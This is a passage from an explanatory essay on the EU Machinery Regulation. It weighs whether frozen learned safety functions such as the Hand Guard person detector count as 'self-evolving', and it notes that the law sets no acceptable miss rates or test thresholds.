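Many learned safety functions, including Hand Guard, do not learn during operation. The regulation's text leaves open the important question of whether these functions count as self-evolving.

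On the narrow reading, a model is "self-evolving" only if it keeps changing after the sale. This is the more natural meaning of the term, and it fits the regulation's references to a learning phase and an intended evolution. CEMA also links the special risk assessment to a machine's behaviour after it reaches the market. The regulation lists software that ensures safety functions separately from self-evolving safety components, so the legislators did not treat all safety software alike.

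Manufacturers have an interest in this reading because it spares some of them an outside assessment. They also have a good technical argument for it. A frozen model always gives the same output for the same input, as Steimers and Schneider emphasise, and a test laboratory can examine exactly the version customers will use.

On the broad reading, "self-evolving" includes behaviour developed through training, even if training ended before the sale. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term and argues that the term covers far more than many technologists might assume. Companies like Intertek may gain customers from a broad reading, but there is a good argument for it. The rules leave little room for safety functions that keep learning, and manufacturers have strong reasons to freeze them. If frozen models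 did not count, the category for learned safety functions could stay almost empty.

Worker-safety bodies also have reason to care about frozen models, because freezing a model leaves the main safety problem unsolved. Hand Guard's model is frozen, yet the accident insurers' institute IFA classified it only as an assistance system because nobody could show that it recognised every hand. IFA was judging the evidence, not interpreting the new regulation. EUROGIP lists vision systems that detect people among its examples of AI that affects machine safety, and does not distinguish between frozen and learning systems.

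The wording favours the narrow reading, but the broad one better fits the purpose of an outside assessment. How much the choice matters in practice depends partly on how a company sells the function. Part B of Annex I also lists protective devices that detect people, and manufacturers can assess these themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Without such standards, a company that sells a frozen person detector as a separate component needs a notified body under either reading.

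If a robot maker builds the same detector into its own robot and does not sell it separately, the robot may not appear in Annex I at all on the narrow reading, so the maker could assess it alone. The robot might also avoid the coming AI requirements, because the AI Act classifies a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. The same frozen model could be subject to very different checks depending on whether the company sells it separately or as part of a robot. Official guidance could remove this inconsistency by stating whether training before the sale counts. Until then, a manufacturer with a frozen stop function would be wise to involve a notified body.

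### Numbers the law leaves out

The regulation does not set a maximum rate at which a machine may fail to detect people, a minimum number of test hours, or a limit on how much a new planner may increase the risk. It also does not specify how quickly someone must be able to correct a machine. After five years of monthly retraining, the robot will have had about 60 planners, and no rule limits how much the last may differ from the first.

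This is partly deliberate, because European product law usually sets the goals and leaves the figures to harmonised standards, which experts can revise more easily. A law that fixed one acceptable miss rate for saws, robots and construction machines would be too strict for some and too lax for others. But EUROGIP reports that harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

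The regulation also covers cases where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective. The machine must then approach the objectives "as far as possible". For a learned stop function, a manufacturer could argue that a 1% miss rate is the best current technology can achieve, while a notified body could reply that a conventional scanner would miss fewer people. The regulation's order of priorities gives the notified body's argument some support, because manufacturers must first eliminate or minimise hazards through the design itself, and only then add protective measures. The regulation does not specify an acceptable miss rate.
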